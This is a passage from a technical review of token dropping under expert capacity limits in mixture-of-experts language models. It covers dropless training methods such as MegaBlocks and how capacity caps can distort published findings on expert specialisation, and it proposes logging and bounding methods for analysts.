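An engineer can avoid drops without changing the routine by setting the capacity at every step to the load of the busiest expert. Tutel, the system by Hwang and colleagues, has this option. However, every other expert's input must then be padded to the same size.

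### Blocks of different heights

MegaBlocks avoids that price by treating all the experts' products as parts of one large product. It first sorts the token vectors by expert, so that the top n_1 rows of a matrix X belong to expert 1, the next n_2 rows to expert 2, and so on. The experts' first weight matrices stand side by side in a second matrix, W. The full product XW would combine every token with every expert, but the layer needs only the blocks on the diagonal. With three experts, these are

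$$\begin{pmatrix} X_1W_1 & & \\ & X_2W_2 & \\ & & X_3W_3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Block i has n_i rows. If all the blocks have the same height, this is equivalent to batched multiplication. But the blocks can have different heights, so no expert needs a capacity limit.

To compute such a matrix, MegaBlocks divides each diagonal block into squares of 128 by 128 entries and skips everything else. An expert with 300 tokens and an inner layer 3,072 units wide needs three rows of 24 squares. The list of squares changes with the router's choices, so the software rebuilds it for every layer at every step. Gale and colleagues wrote their own GPU routines partly because an existing library was designed for a fixed pattern of squares. The layer then multiplies the blocks by the experts' second weight matrices, stacked on top of one another. Because the matrix is zero outside the diagonal blocks, each token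 is multiplied only by its own expert's weights. Finally, the layer puts the rows back in their original order and scales them by the gate values.

Some padding remains. Each expert's rows have to fill whole squares, so MegaBlocks adds rows of zeros up to the next multiple of 128.

Grouped matrix multiplication removes even that requirement in principle, because it runs separate products together while letting each have its own size. Gale and colleagues considered this approach but preferred block-sparse routines, which have uses outside mixture-of-experts models. NVIDIA's Megatron Core uses grouped multiplication. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, one version launches the experts' products so that they overlap in time, and another fuses them into a single GPU program, which works better when there are many products.

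The next table compares the methods for 512 tokens and four experts with loads of 300, 128, 70 and 14:

| Method | Rows computed | Rows of padding | Tokens dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capacity, factor 1.0 | 512 | 172 | 172 |
| Capacity raised to the largest load | 1,200 | 688 | 0 |
| MegaBlocks | 768 | 256 | 0 |
| Grouped multiplication | 512 | 0 | 0 |

MegaBlocks looks wasteful here because these loads are small. Gale and colleagues expected thousands or tens of thousands of tokens per expert. With 4,096 tokens per expert, an average of about 64 extra rows adds less than 2 per cent.

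In tests on models of three sizes, MegaBlocks trained 1.38, 2.0 and 4.35 times as fast as Tutel did with its capacity raised to avoid dropping tokens. The advantage grew with model size because padding used so much memory that Tutel had to process fewer sequences at a time. MegaBlocks also reached the same validation loss 1.38, 1.37 and 1.18 times as fast as Tutel did when it dropped tokens at the most efficient fixed capacity factor.

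### What the logs show without a cap

In a dropless layer, every admission rate is 1, so the admission-rate formula leaves the odds between two kinds of token unchanged. Load charts show the true imbalance between experts. The position effects that full experts cause also disappear, so a popular expert no longer looks like a specialist in system prompts.

When no token is dropped, whether an expert processes a token no longer depends on the other tokens in the group. A prompt produces the same routing statistics whether it runs alone or in a batch with many others, apart from small rounding differences that may change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen.

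Removing the cap can change the router's choices in every mixture-of-experts layer after the first, so choices logged in a capped model may differ from those the same weights would make without the cap. A fully dropped token leaves the first such layer without any expert's output, so the next router scores a different vector and may choose a different expert. Self-attention also spreads the difference to other tokens, including tokens that kept all their assigned experts.

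Systems that process every assignment still have to handle overloaded devices, and some of their fixes can affect the logs. Megatron Core's ECHO feature copies busy experts to devices with spare room and updates the routing map to send tokens to the copies. An analyst who reads the updated map has to add the copies together, or one expert with 800 tokens could look like two with 400 each. Huawei's report *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a training system for a 718-billion-parameter model that predicts each expert's load and moves experts between devices to even out the work. This changes where an expert runs but not which tokens it processes.

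Logs from speed benchmarks can also mislead. NVIDIA's benchmarks for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B force the router to spread tokens evenly, so load charts from runs like these would be flat whatever the router had learned.

### What the model learns from a dropped token

So far we have kept the weights the same with and without a cap. A cap during training can also affect the weights by changing the gradients.

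Let L be the model's ordinary training loss, or task loss, and g its gradient with respect to the layer's output x′. Let m_i be 1 if expert i processed the token and 0 if it refused it. The layer's output is

$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in T} m_i\,p_i(x)\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x)$$

For the parameters θ_i of expert i, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = m_i\,p_i(x)\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{\!\top} g$$

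and for the router's score h_j for any expert j,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = \sum_{i \in T} m_i\,p_i(x)\,(\delta_{ij} - p_j(x))\; g^{\top}\mathrm{FFN}_i(x)$$

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The product of g and FFN_i(x) is negative when a little more of expert i's output would lower the loss. In that case, training raises the router's score for that expert.

For a fully dropped token, every m_i is zero, so both gradients are zero. The experts get no training signal from the token, and the router gets no feedback on its choice of experts. The residual connection still carries g back to the earlier layers, so the token still contributes to their training.

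The balancing loss behaves differently, because it counts choices. Its gradient with respect to one token's score for expert j is

$$\frac{\alpha E}{N}\;p_j(x)\Big(f_j - \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i\,p_i(x)\Big)$$

This expression doesn't contain m_i, so it is the same for processed and dropped tokens. In the 16-token example, an equals sign has gate values of 0.75 for A, 0.24 for D and 0.01 for B, so the sum in the brackets is 0.39. A's share of choices, 0.5, is above that sum, and D's share, 0.06, is below it. Training therefore lowers the score for A and raises the score for D. If A had processed the token well, the task gradient would have pushed A's score up. Because A dropped the token, that gradient is missing, and the token only moves the router away from A because A is crowded.

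Some models also add the router z-loss, which penalizes large router scores. *ST-MoE* introduced this loss and computes it over all tokens, so dropped tokens contribute to it too.

With top-2 routing, one expert can drop a token that the other processes, and the effect on the router's gradient depends on whether the layer normalises the gate values before or after the capacity check. Suppose normalisation gives gate values ĝ1 and ĝ2 that sum to 1, and let u_1 and u_2 be the products of g with the two experts' outputs. If both experts process the token, the gradient on the first score is ĝ1·ĝ2·(u_1 − u_2), so the router learns which expert helped more. If the second expert is full and the layer normalised before the check, the gradient is ĝ1·ĝ2·u_1, which no longer compares the two experts. If the layer normalises after the check, the remaining weight is always 1, so the router gets no task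 gradient from the token even though an expert processed it.

An expert can still learn about a kind of token that is sometimes dropped. The same router weights score every token, and an equals sign dropped from one group may fit within the cap in the next. The lasting effect should be largest when the dropping policy excludes the same kind of token in group after group, as happens to expert A's newlines under score order. Removing the cap later would let A process newlines, but its weights would still reflect only equals signs.

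### How much do drops cost in training?

Gale and colleagues measured the effect on quality by training small language models on 10 billion tokens of The Pile, a large text collection. Each mixture-of-experts layer had 64 experts and top-1 routing. Compared with a dense model of the same base size, the version with a capacity factor of 1.0 lowered validation loss by 0.15, and the version without drops lowered it by 0.26. The dropless model used Tutel's method of raising the capacity, so the gain came from avoiding drops rather than from the new GPU routines.

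The gap was much smaller in Huawei's pilot experiments with 20-billion-parameter models. At a capacity factor of 1.5, models trained with drops ended with a training loss about 0.008 higher than dropless ones when they had 64 experts, and about 0.017 higher with 256. The gap was probably smaller because the capacity factor left 50 per cent headroom and because the 256-expert baseline gave each token eight experts, including a shared one that processes every token. A token in that baseline could lose part of its computation but never all of it, whereas a dropped token in the top-1 models lost all of it. *Pangu Ultra MoE* also reports that about 6 per cent of tokens were dropped at 20 billion parameters and about 8 per cent at 718 billion, and concludes that larger models drop more tokens, though two sizes are thin evidence for a trend.

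*ST-MoE* gives the best evidence that a later change of capacity can't undo the effects of training. It varied the capacity factor in training and evaluation separately, for models with 32 experts. These are the top-1 results in negative log perplexity, where higher is better:

| Capacity factor in training | Evaluated at the same factor | Evaluated at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −1.428 | −1.404 |
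| 1.0 | −1.397 | −1.384 |
| 1.25 | −1.378 | −1.373 |

More capacity at evaluation improved the model trained at a capacity factor of 0.75 by 0.024. It was still 0.031 behind the model trained at 1.25, although both had the same capacity at evaluation. This difference must come from the weights. For scale, tripling the size of a dense model improved it by 0.090 in the same study.

Fine-tuning gave a different picture. *ST-MoE* fine-tuned a model on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, at four capacities, with and without the balancing loss:

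| Capacity factor in training | Dropped, with balancing | Score | Dropped, without balancing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10.6% | 86.5 | 15.6% | 85.7 |
| 1.25 | 0.3% | 86.7 | 2.9% | 85.8 |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 85.8 | 0.4% | 85.9 |
| 4.0 | 0.0% | 86.4 | 0.0% | 86.4 |

The scores show no clear relation to the drop rate. Two settings that used balancing and dropped almost no tokens differ by 0.6 points, about as much as any effect of dropping in the table. The drop rates are also hard to interpret. The formula in *ST-MoE* leaves room for at most 75 per cent of a group's tokens at a capacity factor of 0.75, so at least 25 per cent should be dropped, but the reported drop rates are 10.6 and 15.6 per cent. The group size may have included padding tokens that took up no capacity.

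In the same study, updating only the parameters outside the experts worked about as well as updating all parameters, which may explain why dropping did so little harm. If the experts hardly need to change during fine-tuning, it matters little that some tokens give them no gradient. The paper itself suggests that dropping may act as regularisation, which limits overfitting.

### Do experts specialise differently when nothing is dropped?

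A dropless model may reach a lower loss simply because it processes more of its tokens, while its experts divide up the text much as before, so a lower loss doesn't show that the experts are more specialised. To find out whether removing the cap changes specialisation, researchers would have to train matched models with and without one and compare what their experts do.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, come closest to this. They trained small models on Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, so that an expert's speciality would be easy to recognise. Most of their models had 270 million parameters and a single mixture-of-experts layer with 32 experts and top-4 routing, enough for each language to have four experts of its own. They then measured routing purity:

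$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} \frac{\max_d f_i^{\,d}}{f_i}$$

f_i is the share of tokens "routed to" expert i, and the numerator counts only the tokens in that expert's most common language. An expert that receives only Thai tokens scores 1. The measure excludes digits, names and other tokens that don't clearly belong to one language.

Without a cap, the best models combined high purity with even loads across the whole batch. As Falke and colleagues tightened the cap, the highest purity they could reach fell, and the lowest validation loss came instead from models balanced strongly within small groups, which drop few tokens but specialise little. They conclude that token dropping prevents specialisation.

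The fall in purity can be read in two ways, because "routed to" could refer to all the tokens assigned to an expert or only to those it processed. If purity counts all assigned tokens, the routers did learn to separate languages less, but if it counts only processed tokens, dropping alone could lower the score. Suppose that each group is one sequence in one language, and that the router assigns every token of a German sequence to the same four experts. With top-4 routing over 32 experts, each of the four receives eight times the mean load, so a capacity factor of 2.0 (counting all four assignments per token) lets it process only a quarter of its German tokens. If 10 per cent of the tokens assigned to one of these experts come from other languages, in sequences where it has spare capacity, it processes all of those. German then makes up 90 per cent of the tokens assigned to that expert but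 only 69 per cent of those it processes, with no change in the router.

This ambiguity doesn't affect the shift in validation loss, which is therefore better evidence that a cap changes which kind of router trains best, at least at this small scale. Falke and colleagues also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters, but used them to test how widely to balance loads rather than the effect of tighter caps.

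*CIPHER-MoE* (2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite effect. In models of more than 250 billion parameters trained on domain-specific tasks, it found that dropping tokens gave better results than rerouting them. It suggests that rerouted tokens shift what an expert trains on and produce gradients that interfere with its speciality. Under strict dropping, each expert instead trains on the best-matching tokens that fit within its capacity. If so, a cap could protect or even sharpen specialisation. However, the comparison was with rerouting, so it doesn't establish that dropping would beat processing every token with its chosen experts.

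Both accounts can be right if the direction of the effect depends on the dropping policy. A cap that keeps the best-matching tokens narrows the range of tokens an expert learns from, while one applied to single-language groups penalises the experts that specialise in a language. Neither study compares the contents of individual experts in matched dropless and capped models, so the size of the effect on expert clusters is unknown.

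### What still shapes the statistics

A dropless model's statistics accurately reflect the router's choices, but load balancing partly shapes those choices. Falke and colleagues found that stronger balancing made loads more even and experts less pure, especially when it applied within a single sequence. If all the tokens in that sequence are German, the balancing loss pushes the router to spread German across all the experts. A flat load chart from a dropless model may therefore reflect this pressure more than any natural division of the text. The four balancing methods they tested differed little once each balanced load over enough sequences.

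One of those methods, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, makes the selected indices a safer record of the router's choices than the gate values. It adds a bias to each expert's score before the top-k selection but leaves the bias out of the weight on the expert's output. Suppose a token's scores are 0.30 for expert A and 0.28 for expert B. B has no bias, but A has a bias of −0.05 because it has been receiving too many tokens, so the token goes to B. An analyst who ranks the experts by their scores without the bias would record A, and would find a gap between choices and processing even though the model drops nothing.

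Top-k counts also leave out experts that narrowly miss a token's top k. An analyst could measure how often this happens by instead counting every expert whose gate value exceeds some threshold.

Caps added at inference, like those in *Capacity-Aware Inference*, bring back every bias of the dropping policy, even though the weights never adapted to a cap. Huawei simulated such caps on its own dropless model and found that tighter ones dropped more tokens.

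### Which open models drop tokens?

Several well-known models train without dropping tokens. *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes both its own model and DeepSeek-V3 as dropless, and NVIDIA's report also describes DeepSeek-V3 this way. Mixtral-8×7B, DeepSeek-MoE-16B and OLMoE dropped tokens in the tests described earlier only because researchers had added a cap. For all of these models, statistics from the unmodified release describe both the router's selections and the tokens the experts processed.

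The training software is weaker evidence. Megatron Core supports training with or without token dropping, and a model's name doesn't indicate which was used. NVIDIA's benchmarks of Qwen3-235B, for instance, don't show how Qwen's developers trained the original. For Qwen, Kimi, gpt-oss or Llama 4, an analyst should look for an explicit statement in the developers' own report or for the capacity setting in the training configuration. Released inference code without a cap shows only how the model runs now.

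Whether tokens are dropped may also change during training. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* recommends the capped mode for early training, when the router is still poorly initialised and loads are hard to predict. A developer who follows this advice and then removes the cap could fairly call most of the run dropless. But Xue and colleagues found that routing settles early, so the experts may have acquired their specialities while the cap was in place.

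## Do the published findings on expert specialisation survive?

Most of the published findings survive. A capacity limit can't produce the strong preferences that researchers report for common tokens, and similar preferences appear in models that never drop tokens. The findings most at risk are those about token positions and rare tokens and, less obviously, reports that experts do not specialise.

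Four questions show how far dropping could have affected a study:

1. Did the developers train the model with a cap?
2. Did a cap apply while the researchers collected their statistics?
3. Did they count the tokens that chose each expert or the tokens it processed?
4. Does the same pattern appear in a dropless model?

Many papers refer only to tokens "routed" to an expert, so it is often unclear whether their counts include dropped tokens. Even then, readers can often work out whether a cap would have strengthened or weakened the reported pattern.

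### Routing by token identity

*OpenMoE* reports that its model routes tokens mainly by their identity and that context has little effect, which Xue and colleagues call context-independent specialisation. They plotted where several common tokens went. The token "ed", which ends words as different as "preferred" and "led", went mostly to a few of the 32 experts. They also listed the ten most frequent tokens for some experts, and related words appeared together: "can", "will" and "would" under expert 31, and "have", "has" and "had" under expert 30.

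OpenMoE had a capacity limit in training, and the plots could show either the router's choices or the tokens the experts processed, but dropping can't explain the result in either case. If the router spread "ed" evenly over all 32 experts, one expert could account for 80 per cent of the processed "ed" tokens only if the other 31 dropped over 99 per cent of theirs. The layer would then drop about 96 per cent of all "ed" assignments. OpenMoE's drop rates were far lower, even at the positions where they were highest.

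A capacity limit is more likely to weaken a token's tendency to go to a particular expert, because a common token helps to fill the expert it is most often routed to while other experts still have room.

The evidence covers only fairly frequent tokens. When Xue and colleagues checked the pattern across the vocabulary, they left out tokens that occurred 128 times or fewer, whose routing always seemed to vary widely. The lists of top tokens are also less reliable near the bottom, where a small difference in admission rates can swap two tokens with similar counts.

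### The same test on dropless models

Xue and colleagues made the same plots for DeepSeek-MoE and Mixtral, which are both dropless. DeepSeek-MoE showed clear context-independent specialisation, but Mixtral did not. The DeepSeek-MoE result is the strongest available evidence that this specialisation doesn't depend on dropping, because the model was trained without a capacity limit.

DeepSeek-MoE has the pattern without dropping, so Mixtral's result isn't evidence that dropping strengthens the pattern. Something other than dropping must explain the difference between the two models. Xue and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's developers built it from a dense model, Mistral-7B, so its experts started out very similar and the model had already learned to use context. They base this on a social media post and say only that it is probable.

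The number of experts is another confound. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so an expert handles 25 per cent of tokens on average. If the router always sends a particular token to a given expert, that is still only four times the average rate. In OpenMoE, with 32 experts and top-2 routing, the maximum is 16 times the average. A chart of Mixtral's routing can therefore look flatter even if its router is as consistent as OpenMoE's. The two models were also trained on different data.

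Mixtral does have some preferences of this kind. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the developers' report, reports that indentation tokens in code always go to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. "self" in Python and "Question" in English often go through a single expert, even though each consists of several tokens. A test on one layer could miss a pattern that is strongest in the first and last layers.

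### How early do routes settle?

*OpenMoE* also reports that routes settle early in training and then hardly change. Xue and colleagues compared the routing of the tokens "ed" and "an" at several checkpoints and found that the distributions almost completely overlapped. Routes stayed the same even after they sharply reduced the share of code in the training data and changed the training objective.

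A cap could hide some changes. If an expert is full at two checkpoints, its processed load is the same at both, even if the router assigns it many more tokens at the second. But a wholesale move of "ed" to another expert would show up in counts of either assigned or processed tokens, so the main finding holds for these tokens.

How early the routes settled is less certain. The developers saved a checkpoint only every 200 billion tokens in a run of 1.1 trillion, so the first comparison comes almost a fifth of the way through training. Xue and colleagues had no checkpoints from the warm-up stage, so their claim that routing settled around then is an inference. They couldn't repeat the test on Mixtral or DeepSeek-MoE, which had no public intermediate checkpoints.

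### Domains and languages in capped models

OpenMoE's experts showed little preference for particular domains. Expert 21 slightly favoured code and expert 10 slightly favoured books, but text from each part of the training corpus was otherwise spread fairly evenly across the experts. Routing differed more between natural languages. Simplified and traditional Chinese text was routed strongly towards experts 5 and 16, while Japanese and Korean text was routed more towards expert 14.

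Drop rates also differed between these tests. The model dropped few tokens on the general corpus and many on the multilingual talks. However, when each group contains only one language, heavy dropping makes language experts harder to detect. Suppose the router assigns 12 per cent of Korean assignments to expert 14, compared with 3 per cent of English ones. With 32 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, the expert can accept only 3.9 per cent of a group's assignments. If nothing else overflows, its share of the processed assignments is 4.2 per cent in Korean and 3 per cent in English, so the ratio between the languages falls from 4 to 1.4. Language specialisation was still clear despite the dropping, so the contrast between languages and domains holds, although its size may be wrong.

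The multilingual model in *ST-MoE* gave a different result. It had experts for numbers, proper names and articles in several languages, but none for a single language. *ST-MoE* attributes this to the training set-up. Each group usually held two to four sequences, and so only a few languages, and the balancing loss encouraged every expert to handle all of them. A cap would also hide any language experts that did form. The finding therefore doesn't show that experts in general fail to specialise by language. Falke and colleagues' dropless models developed clear language experts when loads were balanced over the whole batch.

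### Encoder and decoder experts

The other specialisation results in *ST-MoE* come from a model with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Each has six expert layers with 32 experts. The model is trained to fill gaps in text, each marked by a sentinel token.

The *ST-MoE* researchers passed a batch of text through the model and inspected the token assignments by hand. Each encoder layer had at least one expert for sentinel tokens, and some other encoder experts mainly handled punctuation, verbs, proper names or numbers. *ST-MoE* notes that these are selected examples and that many experts had no clear speciality. The decoder experts had no meaningful speciality.

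To check this, the researchers measured the entropy of the sentinels' routing, which is zero if every sentinel goes to the same expert and 3.5 if they spread evenly over all 32. The entropy ranged from 1.2 to 2.2 in the encoder layers and was 3.4 in every decoder layer. The model had an expert capacity limit during training, but it's unclear whether these figures count all the router's choices or only the tokens that experts processed.

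Dropping is unlikely to explain the encoder's low entropy, for the same reason as with "ed", but it could explain part of the decoder's high entropy. A decoder group had only 456 tokens, compared with 2,048 in the encoder. Suppose 114 tokens in a decoder group are sentinels with the same first-choice expert, and their second choices spread evenly over the other 31 experts. The entropy of their choices is 2.4. If each expert has 28 places and only the first-choice expert overflows, it processes 28 of the sentinels, while the other experts process all 114 second choices. The entropy of the processed assignments is then 3.3, close to that of an even spread.

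At the same capacity factor, an expert would have 128 places in an encoder group, enough for all 114 sentinels. The same router preference could therefore look strong in the encoder and almost disappear in the decoder. The contrast may also arise because decoder groups are smaller and contain a narrower range of tokens, as *ST-MoE* suggests. Counting the router's choices in the decoder would show whether the experts there really lack specialities.

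### Image classes and patch positions

Riquelme and colleagues first trained V-MoE-H/14 at a capacity factor of 1.05, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 classes. For each expert and class, they then averaged the expert's gate values over the patches of all images in that class. In the last few layers, each expert responded mainly to a small set of classes. The model showed similar patterns before fine-tuning.

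The capacity during this analysis is unknown, but the class pattern should hold at any plausible setting. If images arrive in random order, a full expert drops about the same share of patches from every class, so its most common classes stay the same. If the images had arrived one class at a time, each expert would have overflowed on its most common classes, weakening the pattern. Second choices are dropped first when an expert fills up, but they matter little here because, in the last layers, first-choice gate values approach 1 and second-choice values approach 0.

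A separate experiment supports the importance of late-layer routing without relying on counts. In a smaller model, Riquelme and colleagues replaced one router at a time with a random one. Accuracy changed little for most layers but fell when the replaced router was in either of the last two expert layers. A random router spreads tokens evenly over the experts, so extra dropping can't explain the loss.

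The routers in the first few expert layers tended to sort patches by position in the image. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that patches in similar positions look alike, so one expert might learn to handle corners and another the objects in the centre. If an expert fills its places in order of arrival, its admission rate can only fall from an image's first patch to its last. When patches run row by row, a cap could therefore make an expert look like a specialist in the top of the image, but not in its centre. This effect is small when a group holds many images. The position finding probably survives, although researchers would need to test a dropless image model to confirm it.

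### Do experts specialise in domains?

Mixtral's developers looked for topic specialists using text from The Pile, which includes mathematics, biology and philosophy. In three layers, they counted how often the router selected each expert as first or second choice. *Mixtral of Experts* reports no obvious pattern by topic and only a marginal difference for DM Mathematics, a collection of maths problems. Lasy and colleagues repeated the test on a newer model and found little spread around the average selection rate. If domains had dedicated experts, a few experts would receive many times the average share of a domain's tokens and most would receive almost none. Lasy and colleagues note that the relevant domains might not match The Pile's divisions.

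The findings on OLMoE appear to disagree with those on Mixtral. *The Expert Strikes Back* cites OLMoE's developers, Muennighoff and colleagues, for the view that experts specialise in broad domains. Both models are dropless, so token dropping can't explain the disagreement.

*The Expert Strikes Back* offers the explanation that many experts perform a narrow task, which may occur mostly within one domain. The researchers labelled hundreds of experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3. For each expert, they gave a language model the text on which the expert's weighted output was largest, and the model described the expert's role in one sentence. A second model call then used the description to tell new examples for that expert from examples for other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

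The study also compared the tokens that the router sends to an expert with the tokens whose probability the expert raises. It grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters and scored how far an expert's mix of clusters differs from the layer's average, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. At the finest grouping, two OLMoE experts gave very different results:

| Expert's role | Score for tokens received | Score for tokens promoted |
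|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in LaTeX formulas | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Parts of Asian and African names | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The LaTeX expert looks like a generalist when judged by the tokens it receives, but its speciality shows in the predictions it promotes. Counting tokens can therefore miss a specialist even when the model drops none.

A further test supports the labels. A language model wrote prompts to activate each of 30 OLMoE experts, and the researchers checked the prompts by hand. On its own prompts, each expert was usually among the top eight contributors to the predicted word. On prompts for other experts, the router selected it in 20 per cent of cases.

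Token dropping does not distort these findings for OLMoE. Whether the developers of ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3 used a cap in training is unknown, but the labels worked well for all three models. This method would need more care in a capped model, because a dropped token has no expert output and so could never be among the examples used to write a label.

### Evidence about context and causes

*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) shows that routing can follow meaning as well as token identity. It used a sparse autoencoder to find tokens that DeepSeek-R1 treats similarly to "Wait" in its reasoning. These tokens, including "bet", "probably" and "attempt", suggest doubt about the current approach, and most went to the same small set of experts. DeepSeek-R1 is built on the dropless DeepSeek-V3, so a capacity limit can't have created this pattern. Context-independent specialisation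 has therefore been found in some models and for common tokens, but may not hold for every router.

*What Gets Activated* (2026) linked experts in Mixtral, DeepSeek and Qwen models to particular domains and tested their effect. Mixtral scored 0.82 on maths when its maths experts had larger routing weights and 0.78 when they had smaller ones. The DeepSeek and Qwen scores changed in the same direction. The study also examined which positions in a sentence activate certain influential experts. It counted top-k choices, so any position pattern in those counts did not come from token dropping in the same layer.

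Domain differences also exist inside experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected the most important neurons for each domain. The order of importance of neurons within an expert changed between domains, which would not happen if routing alone caused the differences. In one version of the test, selections for the same domain overlapped by 68 to 81 per cent, and selections for different domains by 19 to 37 per cent. A chart of tokens per expert can't show this kind of specialisation, with or without a capacity limit.

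### Which claims are exposed?

The safest findings are those showing that frequent tokens go far more often to some experts than to others. Token dropping at realistic rates can't produce such a strong pattern, and the pattern also appears in dropless models. Claims based on changing a router or an expert's weight are also fairly safe, because they don't depend on counting tokens.

OpenMoE's finding that experts prefer certain positions is more doubtful. Routing varied less with position than with token identity, and drops concentrated late in the sequence could account for some of the variation with position. Findings about rare tokens could be wrong even when the overall drop rate is low, since losing a few tokens can remove a rare kind from the list of tokens routed to an expert.

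Figures for load, co-activation and how often neighbouring tokens share an expert need to state whether they count routing choices before or after tokens are dropped. In Mixtral's higher layers, neighbouring tokens shared an expert more often than expected by chance (12.5 per cent for first choices, 46 per cent if either choice counts). In a capped model, runs of tokens that choose the same expert are especially likely to fill it, so counting only processed tokens could understate how often neighbours choose the same expert.

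Comparisons between domains can be distorted whenever their drop rates differ. Finding little difference between domains is weaker evidence than finding a large one, because a cap limits how many of any group's tokens an expert can process and so can make a specialised router look unspecialised.

| Study and finding | Cap in training? | Cap in analysis? | What it counts | Seen in a dropless model? | Verdict |
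|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riquelme and colleagues: image classes, late layers | Yes, 1.05 | Unknown | Average gate values | Unknown | Survives |
| Riquelme and colleagues: patch positions, early layers | Yes, 1.05 | Unknown | Average gate values | Unknown | Probably survives |
| *ST-MoE*: encoder experts for kinds of token | Yes | Unknown | Unclear | Similar patterns in DeepSeek-MoE and OLMoE | Survives for frequent tokens |
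| *ST-MoE*: no decoder or language specialists | Yes | Unknown | Unclear | No; dropless models can have language experts | Exposed |
| *OpenMoE*: routing by token identity | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes in DeepSeek-MoE, no in Mixtral | Survives for frequent tokens |
| *OpenMoE*: routes settle early | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Not tested on Mixtral or DeepSeek-MoE | Survives for "ed" and "an"; timing uncertain |
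| *OpenMoE*: position preferences | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown | Exposed |
| *Mixtral of Experts*: few topic patterns, some token patterns | No | No | Choices | Yes, Mixtral itself | Survives |
| Muennighoff and colleagues: domain experts in OLMoE | No | No | Both counts agree | Yes, OLMoE itself | Survives, but its interpretation is disputed |
| *The Expert Strikes Back*: fine-grained task experts | No for OLMoE, unknown for the others | No for OLMoE, unknown for the others | Choices and expert outputs | Yes, OLMoE | Survives |
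| Lasy and colleagues: little domain preference | Unknown | Unknown | Routed tokens | Yes, Mixtral | Survives for The Pile's divisions |
| *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*: experts for reasoning patterns | No | No | Choices | Yes, DeepSeek-R1 itself | Survives |
| *What Gets Activated*: experts that affect a domain | No for Mixtral, unknown for the others | No for Mixtral, unknown for the others | Choices and changed weights | Yes, Mixtral | Survives |
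| *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*: domain differences inside experts | Unknown | Unknown | Neuron scores on routed tokens | Unknown | Probably survives |

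## How can an analyst measure and correct the distortion?

The right method depends on whether the analyst is studying the router's preferences or what an expert computed. An expert computes only on the tokens it processes, so adding the dropped ones back would introduce an error in the second case.

### Logging the choices and the mask

The simplest remedy is to record both the assignments the router chose and those the experts processed. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the analyst saves every token's top-k expert indices before the code applies the capacity limit, then saves one bit per assignment for whether the expert processed it. The same record should hold the gate values, the token's group, and its position in the group and in its own sequence. This takes little storage. For a million tokens, 24 such layers, top-2 routing and up to 256 experts, the indices take 48 MB, the processing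 bits 6 MB and 16-bit gate values 96 MB.

On systems with several devices, routing counts depend on where they are taken. According to NVIDIA's documentation, Megatron Core drops tokens before the devices exchange them, so counts taken on the device that holds an expert exclude every dropped token. The library also computes capacity from the number of tokens on each device, so spreading the same batch over more devices tends to raise the drop rate.

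Comparing the number of tokens routed to each expert with the number it processed catches many logging mistakes. If the router assigns n tokens in a group to an expert with capacity C, the expert must process exactly the smaller of n and C, provided the layer doesn't reroute tokens or exclude any at random. This check would have caught the DeepSpeed fault, in which experts dropped tokens while they still had room. In a dropless run, the processed assignments in every layer must add up to k times the number of tokens. It is worth confirming this total even if the settings suggest that nothing is dropped. For example, MaxText's sparse mode has a buffer setting that can cause dropping at positive values, and only −1 makes the buffer large enough for the worst case.

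A published result should give drop rates by expert, layer, token type and position. It should also state the capacity factor, the size and layout of the groups, and the dropping policy, because without them drop curves like those in *OpenMoE* are hard to compare with those of other models.

If the documentation doesn't name the policy, an experiment on the first expert layer can often identify it. The analyst runs one group twice unchanged, then once more with its sequences in a different order. If the two identical runs drop different tokens, the policy is random. If the dropped tokens change only after the reordering, the policy assigns places in order of arrival. *Capacity-Aware Inference* notes that rearranging the sequences in a batch does not affect score order.

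### Which experts lost nothing?

When a log contains only processed tokens and the analyst can't run the model again, they can still identify experts that dropped no tokens. If each token chooses its experts and the layer neither reroutes tokens nor excludes any at random, an expert with unused capacity in a group processed every token in that group that chose it.

GShard's random draw breaks this rule. So does a similarity threshold in *CIPHER-MoE*, which excludes a token from an expert if the token's vector is too dissimilar to the expert's row of the router matrix, even when the expert has spare capacity.

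Empty places also reveal the total number of drops. *Turn Waste into Worth* (2024) points out that when a layer has exactly as many places as assignments, the number of dropped tokens equals the number of padding rows. With a capacity factor F and N tokens in the group, the general relation is

$$\text{drops} = \text{empty places} - (F-1)\,kN$$

In the 16-token example, the four empty places in C and D match the four dropped assignments.

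Keeping only the groups in which an expert had room biases the sample, because an expert fills up in the groups that contain many of the tokens usually routed to it. In the earlier example of an expert with 64 places per group, the router selected it for 100 equals signs in one group and 28 newlines in the other. Only the second group has empty places, so an analyst who kept that group alone would find no equals signs among the expert's tokens.

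### Bounds on the true mix

Suppose that a full expert processed m of the n tokens that chose it, and that one kind of token has a share q of the processed ones. The n − m lost tokens could include none of that kind or consist of nothing else. Its true share p of the chosen set therefore lies in the range

$$\frac{qm}{n} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{qm + n - m}{n}$$

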